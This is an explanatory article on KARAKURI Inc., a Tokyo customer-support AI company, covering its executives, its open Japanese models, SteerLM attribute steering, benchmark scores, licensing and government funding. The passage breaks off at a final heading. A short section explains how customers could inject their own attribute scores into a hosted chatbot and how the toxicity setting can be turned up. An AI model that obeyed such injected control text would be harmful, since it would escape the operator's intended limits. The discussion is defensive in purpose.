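# The leaders of KARAKURI Inc. and its open Japanese language models

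## The company, its leaders and their views on AI

KARAKURI Inc. is a Tokyo company that sells artificial intelligence for customer support and publishes Japanese language models that anyone can download. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a passage or answer a question; ChatGPT runs on one. Shimon Oda is KARAKURI's chief executive, Tomofumi Nakayama is the director in charge of products, and Yuki Yoshida leads its technical work. The company is named after an old Japanese word for a clever mechanism.

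### What the company sells

KARAKURI started with chatbots, and Zawya's market-data profile, *KARAKURI INC*, still lists the KARAKURI chatbot first in its business summary. The chatbot answers customers' questions in a text window. The company also sells GeN, an AI agent for customer support, meaning software that carries out the steps of a task as well as answering questions about it. Its customers are mostly large Japanese companies, and AWS, the Amazon cloud division that supplies KARAKURI's computing, reports thousands of customer interactions a day. In April 2026 Helpfeel, a Kyoto company that builds searchable help pages and has worked on more than 800 websites, agreed to sell both products alongside its own. Helpfeel (2026) also expects to sell mainly to large companies.

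KARAKURI later added telephone support, announcing a voice agent in May 2026. In a press release that October, *カラクリとHighlanders、音声AI×ヒューマノイドによる「AI大道芸人」を共同開発* (2026), the company reported that the agent had automatically resolved 52.7% of night-time enquiries at the insurer Mitsui Direct. The release doesn't give the number of calls or define "resolved", which makes the figure hard to interpret. In call records, a caller who gives up and hangs up can look much like one who got an answer.

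Some of the company's tools don't interact with customers. Yoshida described two in a March 2025 interview, GENIAC's *Challengers Taking On Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2025). GENIAC is a Japanese government programme that supports developers of generative AI, and it had selected KARAKURI the year before. One tool sorts through customers' messages to a chatbot, identifies the points that confuse them, and alerts the client's staff when complaints about one thing pile up. The other draws up shift rosters for call centres, which need enough people on the phones at every hour of the month, while call volumes vary through the day and employees have their own preferences about when they work. It uses mathematical optimisation to search for the roster that best fits a written set of constraints. Yoshida said that this can take about three days by hand and that the program does it in seconds.

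### Why Japanese customer support is hard for a language model

Nakayama told AWS that Japanese customers often expect better service than customers elsewhere, and that a small mistake or a wrong honorific can make them unhappy. He gave no evidence for the comparison with other countries, and the remark appears in a customer story that advertises Amazon's chips. But his point about honorifics is easy to check against Japanese grammar.

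Japanese verbs change with the relative standing of the people in the sentence. The verb for a customer looking at a document is the respectful *goran ni naru*, and for an employee it is the humble *haiken suru*. Asking a customer to *haiken* something is intelligible but rude, because it humbles the customer. An employee also drops the honorific from a manager's name when talking to a customer, but uses it when talking to the manager. So besides knowing polite phrases, a model has to keep track of who is speaking, to whom and about whom throughout a conversation.

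Speech adds another difficulty, because many written Japanese words have more than one reading and the correct one depends on the context. For example, 市場 is read *shijō* when it means a financial market and *ichiba* when it means a street market. A model that reads its answers aloud must choose the right reading every time. A support desk's answers also have consequences that casual chat does not, since a customer who hears the wrong refund deadline may well hold the company to it.

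### Base models, fine-tuning and open weights

A language model consists largely of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text. Training a model from random values costs far more than adapting an existing one, so a small company has good reason to adapt one.

A base model is the existing model from which a developer starts. The base model for KARAKURI's 2025 project under GENIAC was Qwen2.5 VL 32B, according to *日本のカスタマーサポートのための高品質AIエージェントモデルの開発・事業成果概要*, a project summary from NEDO, one of the two government bodies behind the programme. Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. "VL" means that the model takes in images as well as text, and "32B" means that it has about 32 billion parameters.

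A developer can then train the base model further. In continued pretraining, the model still learns to predict what comes next, but from a large amount of additional ordinary text, in this case Japanese, to improve its command of the language. Fine-tuning uses selected examples of the behaviour the developer wants, such as a support agent politely explaining the steps for returning a jacket in the right order. After many thousands of such examples, the model tends to answer in the same manner, even on questions that none of the examples covered.

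People can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, and run the model on their own machines, though some licences forbid commercial use. According to the NEDO summary, KARAKURI planned to distribute its work inside its own subscription products, through cloud marketplaces such as Amazon's, and as open models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Subscribers to a KARAKURI product never handle the weights, and the company can change or withdraw the model behind it, but it cannot recall a copy of an open model that somebody has already downloaded.

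### The founding and the people in charge

KARAKURI gives its founding date as 3 October 2016. Zawya lists the same day as the date of incorporation, and Yoshida also puts the founding in October 2016 in the GENIAC interview. Zonebourse, a French-language market-data site, lists Oda as founder from 3 October 2017. The matching day and month suggest that the year is a mistake, as does another Zonebourse entry, *Shimon Oda*, which lists him as founding the company in 2016 and as chief executive since it began.

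It is less clear who founded KARAKURI than when it was founded. Of these sources, only Zonebourse names Oda as the founder, and it is weak evidence because it gives two different dates for the same event. KARAKURI's October 2026 release identifies Oda as representative director and chief executive but does not mention a founder. Nakayama was also there early, as Yoshida recalls meeting him as the company's chief technology officer around the time of the founding. Oda may have founded KARAKURI alone or with others.

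Yoshida told GENIAC that Oda, the chief executive, originally worked in customer support operations, and gave this as one reason why the company specialises as it does. Zonebourse lists Oda as a board member of E-Guardian from 2013 to December 2015. E-Guardian's president, Takatani, describes its business in *To Shareholders and Investors* as monitoring what people post online, customer support, debugging and cyber security. Zonebourse also still lists Oda as representative director of EG Human Solutions, an E-Guardian company that trains and supplies staff, in a post dating from September 2014. Given the problem with Zonebourse's other date, that listing may be out of date.

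Nakayama has moved from chief technology officer to chief product officer. An undated profile, Zonebourse's *Tomofumi Nakayama*, lists him as director and chief technology officer, but Yoshida was already speaking of that job in the past tense in March 2025. By April 2026 Nakayama was appearing publicly as chief product officer, and KARAKURI's October 2026 release gives his title as director and chief product officer. He explains the company's AI to journalists and at industry events, or at least did so on the two 2026 occasions described below.

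Yoshida won silver medals at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics while at school. He took a medical degree at the University of Tokyo and worked as a resident before returning to the university in 2016 for graduate research on the brain, which led him to artificial neural networks. He officially joined KARAKURI as tech lead in 2019 but had helped with development since just after the company's founding, and he told GENIAC that he was involved in basically all of it. In the research and development division, he decides which technique suits a problem and then builds the system. In 2025 he still saw patients once a week and hoped to eventually develop AI for medicine.

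AWS describes both Yoshida and a colleague, Yasuhisa Nakashima, simply as researchers. In AWS's account, Nakashima says that Amazon's services made KARAKURI's own services more reliable and helped the company find customers. He does not give his opinion of AI there.

### The case for Japanese models

In the March 2025 interview, Yoshida argued that Japanese companies "truly need a domestically built LLM" (large language model). He thought ChatGPT was excellent but did not fully meet the needs of Japanese customer support, because Japanese is complex and hard to train a model on. He also argued that a domestic model would help keep corporate information from leaking to foreign companies.

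Yoshida's claim about language is testable, but he cited no test of it in the interview. It also concerns ChatGPT as it stood in early 2025, so it would need to be checked again for each new generation of general-purpose models.

When a company uses a hosted service such as ChatGPT, its customers' questions go to the provider's servers, and the company then depends on the provider's conduct and on the law of the provider's country. Running a model on its own machines removes that exposure, and this benefit has little to do with who trained the model. For example, a copy of Qwen on a server in Osaka need not send anything to Alibaba. Upstage (2025), a Korean AI company that works with KARAKURI, advertises their joint model Syn Pro partly by saying that it can run entirely inside a customer's network, which would address Yoshida's worry about security.

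KARAKURI's own reliance on foreign suppliers complicates the argument further. Its 2025 model started from a Chinese one, which the economy ministry's definition of a domestic model allows, and AWS says KARAKURI has relied on its services for core infrastructure since 2016. A customer of KARAKURI's hosted products may therefore still have its data on an American company's cloud. This differs from handing the data to a foreign AI developer, since a cloud host ordinarily stores and processes data on the client's instructions and has no need to read it. "Domestic" here seems to mean only that a Japanese company did the later training and answers for the result.

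More broadly, Yoshida expects AI to end up in everything. He calls this "AIoT", meaning AI added to the "internet of things", the network of connected everyday objects, and gives the example of a vending machine that chats to its customers. His enthusiasm dates from November 2022, when he got hold of ChatGPT and within three days had built an animated online presenter that replied to viewers' comments automatically. When the interviewer asked whether "an era where AI can do anything" meant AI solving many of society's problems, he said yes, reasoning that if there are 10,000 problems, people can build an AI tool for each. His forecast is about AI spreading widely through many separate tools, and he did not discuss how capable any single system might become.

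He also gave an example closer to KARAKURI's own business. Better speech recognition, he said, would let AI follow a support call and put the right information on the human operator's screen, which would shorten the call and lighten the operator's work. Fourteen months later, KARAKURI was selling a voice agent that takes calls itself.

Nakayama made a narrower case for domestic AI on 6 April 2026, at a session for journalists in Helpfeel's Tokyo office. At the time, some in the software industry were arguing that "SaaS is dead". SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers rent over the internet, and the fear is that they will stop renting it once AI agents can do the underlying work. New agent functions from the American developer Anthropic had stirred up the argument that February. KARAKURI sells SaaS, so the argument concerned its own business.

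Oda was not one of the speakers. Helpfeel's chief executive, Isshu Rakusai, talked first, about conversations in Silicon Valley between January and March 2026: investors there had begun to look at how much a company spends on AI usage, as a sign of how much of the work AI is doing, and he expected AI companies to sell results more than products. Nakayama then took up the question of whether Japanese AI can compete with foreign AI at all. As Helpfeel (2026) summarised the talk, he named three areas where it can:

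- specialised fields, where a developer fits a model closely to a particular task;
- fields with data of their own, for which public data is no substitute;
- fields such as defence, finance and medicine, where being self-sufficient has value in itself.

He added that Japan has an advantage in *genbaryoku*, roughly the ability of frontline workers to improve how they work.

These areas offer different kinds of reasons to choose a Japanese model. If a Japanese model is better at insurance calls because its developer has records of such calls, a buyer can measure the advantage, but it lasts only until foreign developers get similar data or no longer need it. A defence ministry that values self-sufficiency might sensibly choose a weaker model that no foreign supplier can switch off, and a benchmark could not show that choice to be wrong. The self-sufficiency argument is weaker for models built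 on foreign base models, because the developer keeps the weights it has already downloaded but has no assurance of getting the next version.

Nakayama also seems to concede a good deal by leaving general-purpose models off his list. Yoshida had based much of his case on the Japanese language itself, while Nakayama, a year later, based his on specialisation, data and control. I would not call this a contradiction, and it would be rash to infer a change of company policy from it, because two people were speaking on two occasions and Helpfeel's account is a paraphrase by a business partner that announced its sales agreement with KARAKURI at the same event.

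### The rapping robot, and what "safety" means in it

Nakayama's other public remark of 2026 came in the announcement of a robot performance. On 20 October, KARAKURI and Highlanders, a University of Tokyo start-up that makes humanoid robots, announced an "AI street performer" for a festival in Shizuoka, with four twenty-minute shows planned for 31 October and 1 November. Audience members would call out a topic, and Highlanders' robot, N, would rap about it. Nakayama commented in KARAKURI's release that AI proves its real value only among people in unpredictable places, not in the laboratory. This view is convenient for a company that sells to call centres, but it is also a reasonable standard, and it implies that KARAKURI's own benchmark scores don't prove the real value of its models.

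The release describes how the performance should work. The system takes in the topic and writes several candidate lyrics in parallel, each of which has to make sense, rhyme and fit the beat. An AI scorer picks the best one, and a filter blocks inappropriate language. The system then turns the chosen lyric into singing instructions, synthesises the voice, and lays it over the music with subtitles. The whole process should take tens of seconds. Highlanders handles the robot's movements, its physical safety and its operation on the day.

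KARAKURI says the filter draws on what it learned in customer support, where a chatbot that insults a caller embarrasses the client. It calls the aim "brand safety". The release came out before the shows, so it describes the filter's design but contains no evidence of how well it worked with a crowd.

KARAKURI uses "alignment" in a similar way elsewhere in its publicity. Karakuri and Upstage's *カラクリ×Upstage* (2025), which announced an earlier joint model, Syn, advertises high marks for "alignment", explained as safety and ethics, on a public leaderboard for Japanese models. Researchers who worry about advanced AI use the word for the larger problem of getting a system to pursue what people actually intend. The toxicity score in KARAKURI's 2024 models is also narrower than this, since it concerns the wording of answers. A company can do all of this work well whatever its leaders think about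 the dangers of AI or the laws that should govern it.

In these interviews, releases and press accounts, Oda, Nakayama, Yoshida and Nakashima say nothing about those dangers and laws, including regulation, copyright and extreme risk, and this is not evidence of a position either way.

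## The 70B and 8x7B models of 2024

KARAKURI published two pairs of open-weight models in 2024. KARAKURI LM 70B and its chat version, released in January, have about 70 billion parameters and are based on Meta's Llama 2. The 8x7B Chat and 8x7B Instruct models followed later in the year and are based on a model made at Tokyo Institute of Technology. KARAKURI fine-tuned its chat and instruct models with SteerLM, which lets whoever runs the model ask for a shorter or simpler answer by setting a number.

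### Teaching Llama 2 more Japanese

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Every token takes computing time, and a model can take in only so many at once. A vocabulary made for English covers Japanese badly. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company that also adapts foreign models, explains that English-based models often break a single Japanese character into several tokens. In its example, a sentence takes five tokens in one model and three in another with a better vocabulary. Rakuten enlarged its own model's vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 48,000, according to *RakutenAI-7B* (2024).

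KARAKURI also began by adding Japanese vocabulary to Llama 2, though its model card (the model's documentation page on Hugging Face) doesn't give the number of new tokens. A model must see a new token in many sentences before the token is useful, so KARAKURI then continued pretraining. An early copy of the card lists the training text as mC4, CC100 and OSCAR, which are large multilingual collections of web pages; RedPajama, an open collection of mostly English text; and the company's internal Japanese corpora. In slides from AWS (2025), Nakayama says that the training data included a customer-support corpus that KARAKURI had collected itself.

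According to LLM-jp, a list of Japanese models maintained by volunteers, the training text came to only 16 billion tokens, compared with 100 billion for Stability AI's Japanese version of the same Llama 2 model. More text would probably have helped. 藤井, 中村 and colleagues at Tokyo Institute of Technology gave three sizes of Llama 2, including 70B, the same kind of further training and found that its Japanese kept improving as the amount of text grew (*継続事前学習による日本語に強い大規模言語モデルの構築*).

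KARAKURI then fine-tuned the model on conversations. Some came from OASST2, a public collection that volunteers wrote and rated for the Open Assistant project, and others came from the company's own data. Only 2.5% of the tokens in these conversations were Japanese. KARAKURI also mixed in ordinary text like that used in the previous stage, a step it describes as unusual. The card gives no reason, but a model trained on a narrow range of text tends to lose some of what it learned earlier, and training only on mostly English conversations could have weakened the Japanese it had just learned.

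### The chips and the cost

KARAKURI trained the 70B model on Trainium, Amazon's chip for training AI models, instead of the usual graphics processors (GPUs). It used 32 trn1.32xlarge servers. Sixty-four such servers contain 1,024 Trainium chips (AWS, 2024), so KARAKURI had 512. The company ran its finished models on a related Amazon chip, Inferentia. According to *TrainiumでLLMを学習してInferentiaにデプロイする*, a tutorial on KARAKURI's technical blog, the two chips have the same kind of core but differ in how fast they can exchange data with neighbouring chips. That speed matters a great deal when hundreds of chips are training one model.

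The company came to Trainium through a support programme that AWS Japan launched in 2023 for developers of language models. AWS (2023) offered help with choosing and securing computers, technical support, and help finding customers. It also set aside about $6 million in credits for all participants combined, to cover part of their pretraining costs. Fifteen organisations completed the programme, and twelve of them trained on Trainium.

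AWS reports that Trainium cut KARAKURI's training costs by over 50%. This may well be true, but it comes from Amazon's own advertising, and AWS gives neither the sums involved nor the GPU system it used for comparison. It is also unclear whether the figure counts the programme's credits, which would have lowered KARAKURI's bill on any hardware. AWS says KARAKURI had also found it extremely difficult to get enough GPUs. With Trainium, the company had full-scale training under way in two months.

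### How SteerLM works

SteerLM comes from the American chip maker NVIDIA, where Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, proposed it as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training pushes the main model towards answers that would win. This needs complicated machinery, and it leaves the user with whatever mixture of qualities the raters happened to like. SteerLM keeps the qualities separate. NVIDIA describes four steps:

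1. People score a set of answers on several attributes, such as helpfulness and humour, and a small model learns to predict their scores.
2. The small model scores a much larger set of answers that nobody has rated.
3. The main model trains on these answers with the scores written into the prompt, so that it learns what an answer with those scores looks like.
4. The main model writes new answers for the highest quality scores, and trains on them in turn.

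The third step is ordinary fine-tuning with one extra input. If $x$ is the prompt, $a$ the list of attribute scores and $y$ the answer, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, a, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. In other words, the model learns to predict each token of the answer from the prompt, the scores and the answer so far. A rambling answer with a high verbosity score is still a useful example, because it teaches the model what high verbosity means. Afterwards the user writes in the scores they want, and the model produces an answer to match.

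KARAKURI took its attributes from NVIDIA. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people in the United States score 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They added quality, toxicity, humour and creativity from the Open Assistant data, giving the same nine attributes that KARAKURI's models use. They dropped the fourth step because it gained them little. KARAKURI's cards don't specify which steps it carried out.

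The method had practical advantages for a small company. Wang and colleagues' best RLHF model needed five times as much computing as their SteerLM model and scored lower. Their data also contained no output from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's terms forbid using such output to build competitors.

They warned that their English-only data was unlikely to improve answers in other languages, and that people elsewhere might not share Americans' idea of a helpful answer. KARAKURI's results suggest that the warning about language was too pessimistic, at least for a model already given extra training in Japanese. The cultural concern is harder to dismiss for a company that sells Japanese customer service. None of the nine attributes measures politeness or correct use of honorifics.

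### Setting the attributes

According to KARAKURI's card for 8x7B Chat, the software adds a line of nine scores to the end of each user message before the model reads it. The table lists the default scores beside the card's example of changed scores, in which the developer sets helpfulness and complexity to 0.

| Attribute | What it scores | Default | Changed request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | overall use to the person asking | 4 | 0 |
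| Correctness | all the relevant facts, with no errors | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | clear and consistent expression | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | expertise needed to write the answer | 4 | 0 |
| Verbosity | amount of detail | 4 | 4 |
| Quality | how good the answer seems | 4 | 4 |
| Toxicity | vulgar, harmful or biased content | 0 | 0 |
| Humour | sense of humour | 0 | 0 |
| Creativity | willingness to be unconventional | 0 | 0 |

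The changed request is for a correct, detailed answer that anyone could have written and that doesn't help. This is an unusual request, and the model was trained on few examples of it. Helpfulness and correctness scores have a correlation of 0.85 in Wang and colleagues' data, so an answer that scores 4 for one and 0 for the other must be rare. Lowering complexity alone is a more realistic use. The default settings call for the most detailed and expert answer possible, whereas the average answer in that data scored about 1.5 for both verbosity and complexity. A customer who wants to know how to return a jacket would probably prefer an answer with a complexity of 1.

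Some of the controls work better than others. When Wang and colleagues turned up verbosity in their own model, the average answer grew from 422 characters to 1,125. Turning up complexity raised the reading level only from 8.5 to 9.1 in American school grades. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a later paper on the method, points out that the original SteerLM has no explicit check that an answer matches the scores in the request.

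Toxicity works like the other eight settings. A developer can raise it as easily as lower it, and KARAKURI's card for 8x7B Instruct includes an example with toxicity at 4. This is possible because SteerLM, according to NVIDIA's documentation, labels the whole range of possible answers instead of only reinforcing the good ones. A model trained this way learns something about how to write answers at both 0 and 4. Anyone who downloads the weights can change the setting, so it offers no protection against someone who wants abusive text.

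In a hosted chatbot, the company sets the scores and customers don't need to see them, but the scores reach the model in the same stream of text as the customer's message. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steerable by Design* that this mixing of instructions and data, common to today's language models, lets a model mistake one for the other. A customer who knew the format could try typing in their own scores, so a careful operator would remove any scores from customers' messages and check the model's answers separately.

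### The 2024 scores

KARAKURI reported scores on MT-Bench-jp, a Japanese version of the English test MT-Bench. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, split evenly among eight categories such as writing, reasoning, maths and role-play. Some questions differ from the English ones to suit Japanese culture. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, marked every reply out of 10, and a model's score is its average mark. The table combines scores from KARAKURI's model cards for 70B Chat and 8x7B Chat.

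| Model | MT-Bench-jp |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.78 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8.24 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 8.19 |
| **KARAKURI LM 8x7B Chat** | **7.54** |
| Command R+ | 7.31 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 7.24 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 7.13 |
| **KARAKURI LM 70B Chat** | **6.43** |
| Qarasu 14B | 6.26 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 5.23 |
| Swallow 70B Instruct | 4.39 |

The 70B chat model beat Meta's chat version of Llama 2 by 1.20 points in Japanese, a large gap on this test, but was still far below GPT-3.5-Turbo, the cheaper of OpenAI's two models on the list. KARAKURI claimed the highest score among Japanese open models at the time of release. Its lead over Qarasu, a model from the Tokyo company Lightblue with a fifth of the parameters, was small, at 0.17 points. Qarasu scored 6.26, and Lightblue had announced it as a new top Japanese chatbot in *Karasu and Qarasu*. Over 160 replies, the 0.17 lead comes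 to about 27 marks out of a possible 1,600.

KARAKURI's model scored 6.61 in English, and Llama 2 70B Chat scored 6.86. KARAKURI describes this as "comparable" on its model card, which is fair, but if a gap of 0.17 is enough to claim first place, a gap of 0.25 is hardly negligible. Wang and colleagues had reached 7.54 in English with SteerLM and the same Llama 2 base, so KARAKURI's version may have lost some English ability in gaining Japanese. The two teams used different data, though, so the comparison is loose.

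Marks from a model are cheap, fairly consistent and good at separating a strong chatbot from a weak one, but they are much less reliable for close calls. Wang and colleagues also asked twelve volunteers to rank answers to the English questions. Their SteerLM model led Llama 2 70B Chat by 0.68 on MT-Bench, and the volunteers preferred it 57.5% of the time. Users might not notice a lead a quarter of that size. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which used a different judge to mark fluency out of five, found that the judge agreed with the human consensus 73% of the time and that most disagreements were over middling scores.

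The ranking also depends heavily on the choice of test. The Swallow LLM team, from Tokyo Institute of Technology and a national research institute, reported that its models scored highest among open models on another Japanese benchmark in December 2023. On KARAKURI's list a month later, Swallow's 70B chat model came last. MT-Bench-jp tests conversation, so it favours developers who focused on fine-tuning. It has no category for customer support, and GPT-4's marks are weak evidence about honorifics unless someone has checked that GPT-4 can detect incorrect ones.

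These scores date from early 2024. The following year LLM-jp, which also builds models, reported 6.30 on the Japanese test for a model with 1.8 billion parameters, about a fortieth the size of KARAKURI's 70B model. The marking may have changed in between, but that is unlikely to explain much of the smaller model's score.

### The 8x7B models

KARAKURI based 8x7B Chat, one of its next models, on Swallow-MX, which the Tokyo Institute of Technology team had made by further training Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, from the French company Mistral, on Japanese and other text. This let KARAKURI skip that expensive stage and go straight to fine-tuning with SteerLM. Mixtral is a "mixture of experts", a model that contains several sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token. It uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters at a time, so it answers with much less computation than a 70B model,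 although the computer still has to hold all 47 billion in memory.

8x7B Chat scored 7.54 in Japanese, 1.11 points above the 70B chat model, and 7.39 in English, according to metadata that mlx-community reproduced with a converted copy. Most of the improvement in Japanese seems to have come from the better starting point, because Mixtral 8x7B Instruct scored 7.24 before the Swallow team and KARAKURI trained it further. Together they added 0.30, but the scores don't show how much each contributed. In KARAKURI's table, Qwen1.5 72B Chat, an earlier member of the family that KARAKURI built on in 2025, scored higher at 8.19, though it uses more than five times as many parameters per token.

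8x7B Instruct is more of a working tool. KARAKURI trained it on about a billion tokens, and the card breaks them down by dataset:

- about 23% rated conversations, from HelpSteer and OASST2;
- 20% from a corpus of KARAKURI's own;
- about 15% programming help, and another 5% on writing database queries;
- about 15% examples of calling tools;
- about 14% mathematics;
- about 6% questions to answer from supplied documents.

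The small remainder is general instructions, including a set KARAKURI wrote that makes up 0.6% of the total. Training took eight Trainium servers, a quarter of the number used for the 70B model.

The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the information it needs. In the card's example, a user asks for a day trip around Tokyo, and the list contains a web search and an option to answer directly. The model replies with the name of a tool and, for the search, a query. The developer's program then runs the search and passes back the results. The model can also answer from documents in the prompt, so a support desk could include its current refund policy for the model to follow.

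The one fault KARAKURI discloses is that the model sometimes calls tools that aren't on the list. The company tells developers to filter out these calls. A program can do this easily by comparing each tool name with the list, but that check doesn't catch a model that picks the wrong tool from the list or cancels the wrong customer's order. The card gives no figure for how often either kind of mistake happens.

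### What "open" meant

The terms for the 70B models changed within months of their release. An early copy of KARAKURI's card for the chat model lists the licence as Creative Commons BY-SA 4.0, which allows anyone to share and adapt a work, even commercially, if they credit its maker and publish their own versions under the same licence. KARAKURI added that commercial users had to contact the company first, regardless of the licence. It was unclear what would happen to a business that relied on the licence without contacting KARAKURI.

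The later card clearly forbids commercial use unless KARAKURI expressly permits it, and also places the model under Meta's Llama 2 licence. Other people may share and adapt the model, but they must credit KARAKURI whenever they publish the model, a modified version, or its output.

The licence terms changed between the end of January and early May 2024. Around the time of the release, MatrixC7 uploaded a converted copy, *karakuri-lm-70b-v0.1-exl2*, under the Creative Commons licence. The edit history of KARAKURI's chat model runs to 7 May, by which time the licence was listed as "other". The history includes seven edits to the model card after January but doesn't show which one changed the terms.

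KARAKURI gave no reason on the card. The reason may be the base model's licence. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License* (2023) requires anyone who distributes a derivative of Llama 2 to pass on Meta's agreement with it, which is hard to reconcile with a Creative Commons label. But Meta's licence doesn't require a ban on commercial use, so KARAKURI chose to add that.

Outsiders had trouble describing KARAKURI LM's licence. In the online discussion *Modify license of KARAKURI LM*, kaisugi, who runs the LLM-jp list, asked a Japanese chatbot-comparison site to change the model's licence entry to Llama 2. The site's owner replied that KARAKURI's conditions were stricter and suggested "Non-commercial". Kaisugi worried that this would make commercial use sound impossible, when businesses could still ask for permission, but agreed that the label would do for the site.

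KARAKURI released the 8x7B models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell a work if they keep its notices. The base model, Swallow-MX, had the same licence, which allowed this. A rival support company could build 8x7B Chat into a paid product without asking, but needed KARAKURI's consent to do so with the 70B model after the change in its terms. Researchers could download and study the weights of both models, but they could not repeat the 70B model's training because KARAKURI did not release all of the data.

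## Government support and the models of 2025 and 2026

After 2024, KARAKURI moved from text-only models to models that also accept screenshots, as a step towards software that can operate a computer. The Japanese government paid part of the cost through GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge.

### How GENIAC works

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) sets the programme's policy and provides the money. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a state agency that funds industrial research, pays the grants and supervises the projects. METI judges the applications first, then NEDO judges them and makes the final decision. According to METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026), the first development cycle ran from February to August 2024, the second from October 2024 to April 2025, and the third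 from August 2025 to March 2026. A fourth began with the 16 newly selected projects. KARAKURI took part in the second and third cycles.

The main benefit is cheaper computing. METI thought that Japan had capable start-ups that struggled to get enough computing power and data, and the supplementary budget for fiscal 2023 included ¥29 billion to speed up their work. In the third cycle, NEDO offered smaller companies and universities two-thirds of their eligible costs, and larger companies half, according to its call for applications, *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」に係る公募要領* (2025). Only computing time and data preparation by outside contractors were eligible, so a start-up still had to pay its own engineers. All projects together could receive at most ¥10 billion over about six months. KARAKURI's share does not appear in NEDO's project summary or on the model cards, and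 dividing the total evenly would give a poor estimate because training costs vary so much between projects.

In return, developers report to NEDO on their commercial progress every year for five years. If a project makes money, NEDO can ask for some or all of the grant back. Developers also have to tell NEDO, normally a month in advance, before they issue a press release on their results.

METI set out further conditions in a planning document for the same cycle, *「競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」次回公募に関する検討状況について*, but warned that the final terms might differ. Developers were not to train on the benchmarks used to evaluate their models, since a model that has seen the questions can score well from memory. They had to publish benchmark results once the project ended and, on request, disclose which outside AI models they had used to make training data. They did not have to publish the model, although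 NEDO gave credit for openness when it judged applications. For the 2026 calls, METI planned to ask developers to publish their results.

GENIAC also introduces developers to possible customers. About 160 people came to one such event in January 2025, and METI (2026) reports that Nakayama found several companies there that seemed likely to move on to concrete talks. Yoshida told GENIAC that the computing support had been extremely helpful and he also valued the contacts with other developers.

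### KARAKURI's two projects

When the second-cycle project launched in October 2024, Nakayama said KARAKURI would build an accurate AI agent for Japanese customer support that made up fewer answers, along with training data and a benchmark for support tasks (METI, *GENIAC Held a Kickoff Event for Selected Developers!*, 2024).

No suitable Japanese data existed for this, so the company made its own. By January 2025 it had built one dataset that included images and another of people operating computers, according to METI's *GENIAC to Further Support Generative AI Development in Japan* (2025). It had written a tool to record the computer operations and generated artificial examples from patterns it knew from its support business. It had also run trials on Trainium with the existing models InternVL 2.5, Qwen2-VL and QwQ.

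The third-cycle project added speech. At the launch in July 2025, covered in METI's *GENIAC 3rd Cohort Kicks Off, Advancing Japan’s Generative AI Ecosystem* (2025), Nakayama said KARAKURI now wanted an "omni-modal" agent that handles voice as well as text and images, because so much customer support happens by phone. Potential customers may have influenced this, since many visitors at the January event had asked him about voice. He had answered that KARAKURI wasn't working on it but would consider it.

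### The five models

KARAKURI released four open-weight models in this period and developed a fifth, Syn, with Upstage.

| Model | Released | Base model | Training hardware | Terms | Credits GENIAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM 32B Thinking 2501 Experimental | 23 January 2025 | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 16 Trainium servers | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Syn | March 2025 | Solar Mini (Upstage) | Trainium, amount not stated | Commercial, on AWS Marketplace | No |
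| VL 32B Instruct 2507 | 3 July 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct (Alibaba) | 20 Trainium servers | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| VL 32B Thinking 2507 Experimental | 3 July 2025 | VL 32B Instruct | 20 Trainium servers | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| VL 2 8B Thinking 2603 | 27 March 2026 | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (Alibaba) | Trainium2 servers, number not stated | Apache 2.0 | Yes |

A "thinking" model writes out intermediate steps before answering. LM 32B Thinking does this in text only. Featherless' *karakuri-ai/karakuri-lm-32b-thinking-2501-exp* (2025), a listing by a company that hosts open models, gives a release date two days after the meeting at which KARAKURI reported its trials with QwQ. The model was probably a by-product of those trials. The card from Karakuri (2025) labels it experimental and has no test scores.

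Syn is a small model, with 10.7 billion parameters, meant for companies to adapt to their own fields, such as finance or law. KARAKURI and Upstage claimed "top-tier" scores on the Nejumi leaderboard among models with fewer than 14 billion parameters, as of 25 March 2025. An American company, Weights & Biases, runs the leaderboard, so outsiders could check the claim, though KARAKURI and Upstage chose the size limit. They also claimed that Trainium had halved the training cost, citing an article by Amazon.

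The two VL 32B models of July 2025 are vision-language models, which take images as well as text and answer in text. The Instruct version answers directly, and Featherless' *karakuri-ai/karakuri-vl-32b-instruct-2507* (2025) describes it as a general-purpose model for following instructions about images. KARAKURI then trained it further to make the Thinking version, which sometimes stops partway through an answer or fails to mark where its reasoning ends, according to Featherless' *karakuri-ai/karakuri-vl-32b-thinking-2507-exp* (2025). If the end marker is missing, a support product that relies on it might show a customer the model's reasoning.

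VL 2 8B Thinking came out in the last days of the third cycle, so it is probably a result of that project. But Featherless' *karakuri-ai/karakuri-vl-2-8b-thinking-2603* (2026) lists only images and text as inputs, so the model isn't the voice-capable agent Nakayama had described. KARAKURI may have kept the speech work for its own products. The model is a quarter the size of its predecessors. At two bytes per parameter, its weights fill about 16 gigabytes of memory instead of 64. The smaller size saves time and money each time the model runs, which it has to do after every click.

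### From a picture of the screen to a click

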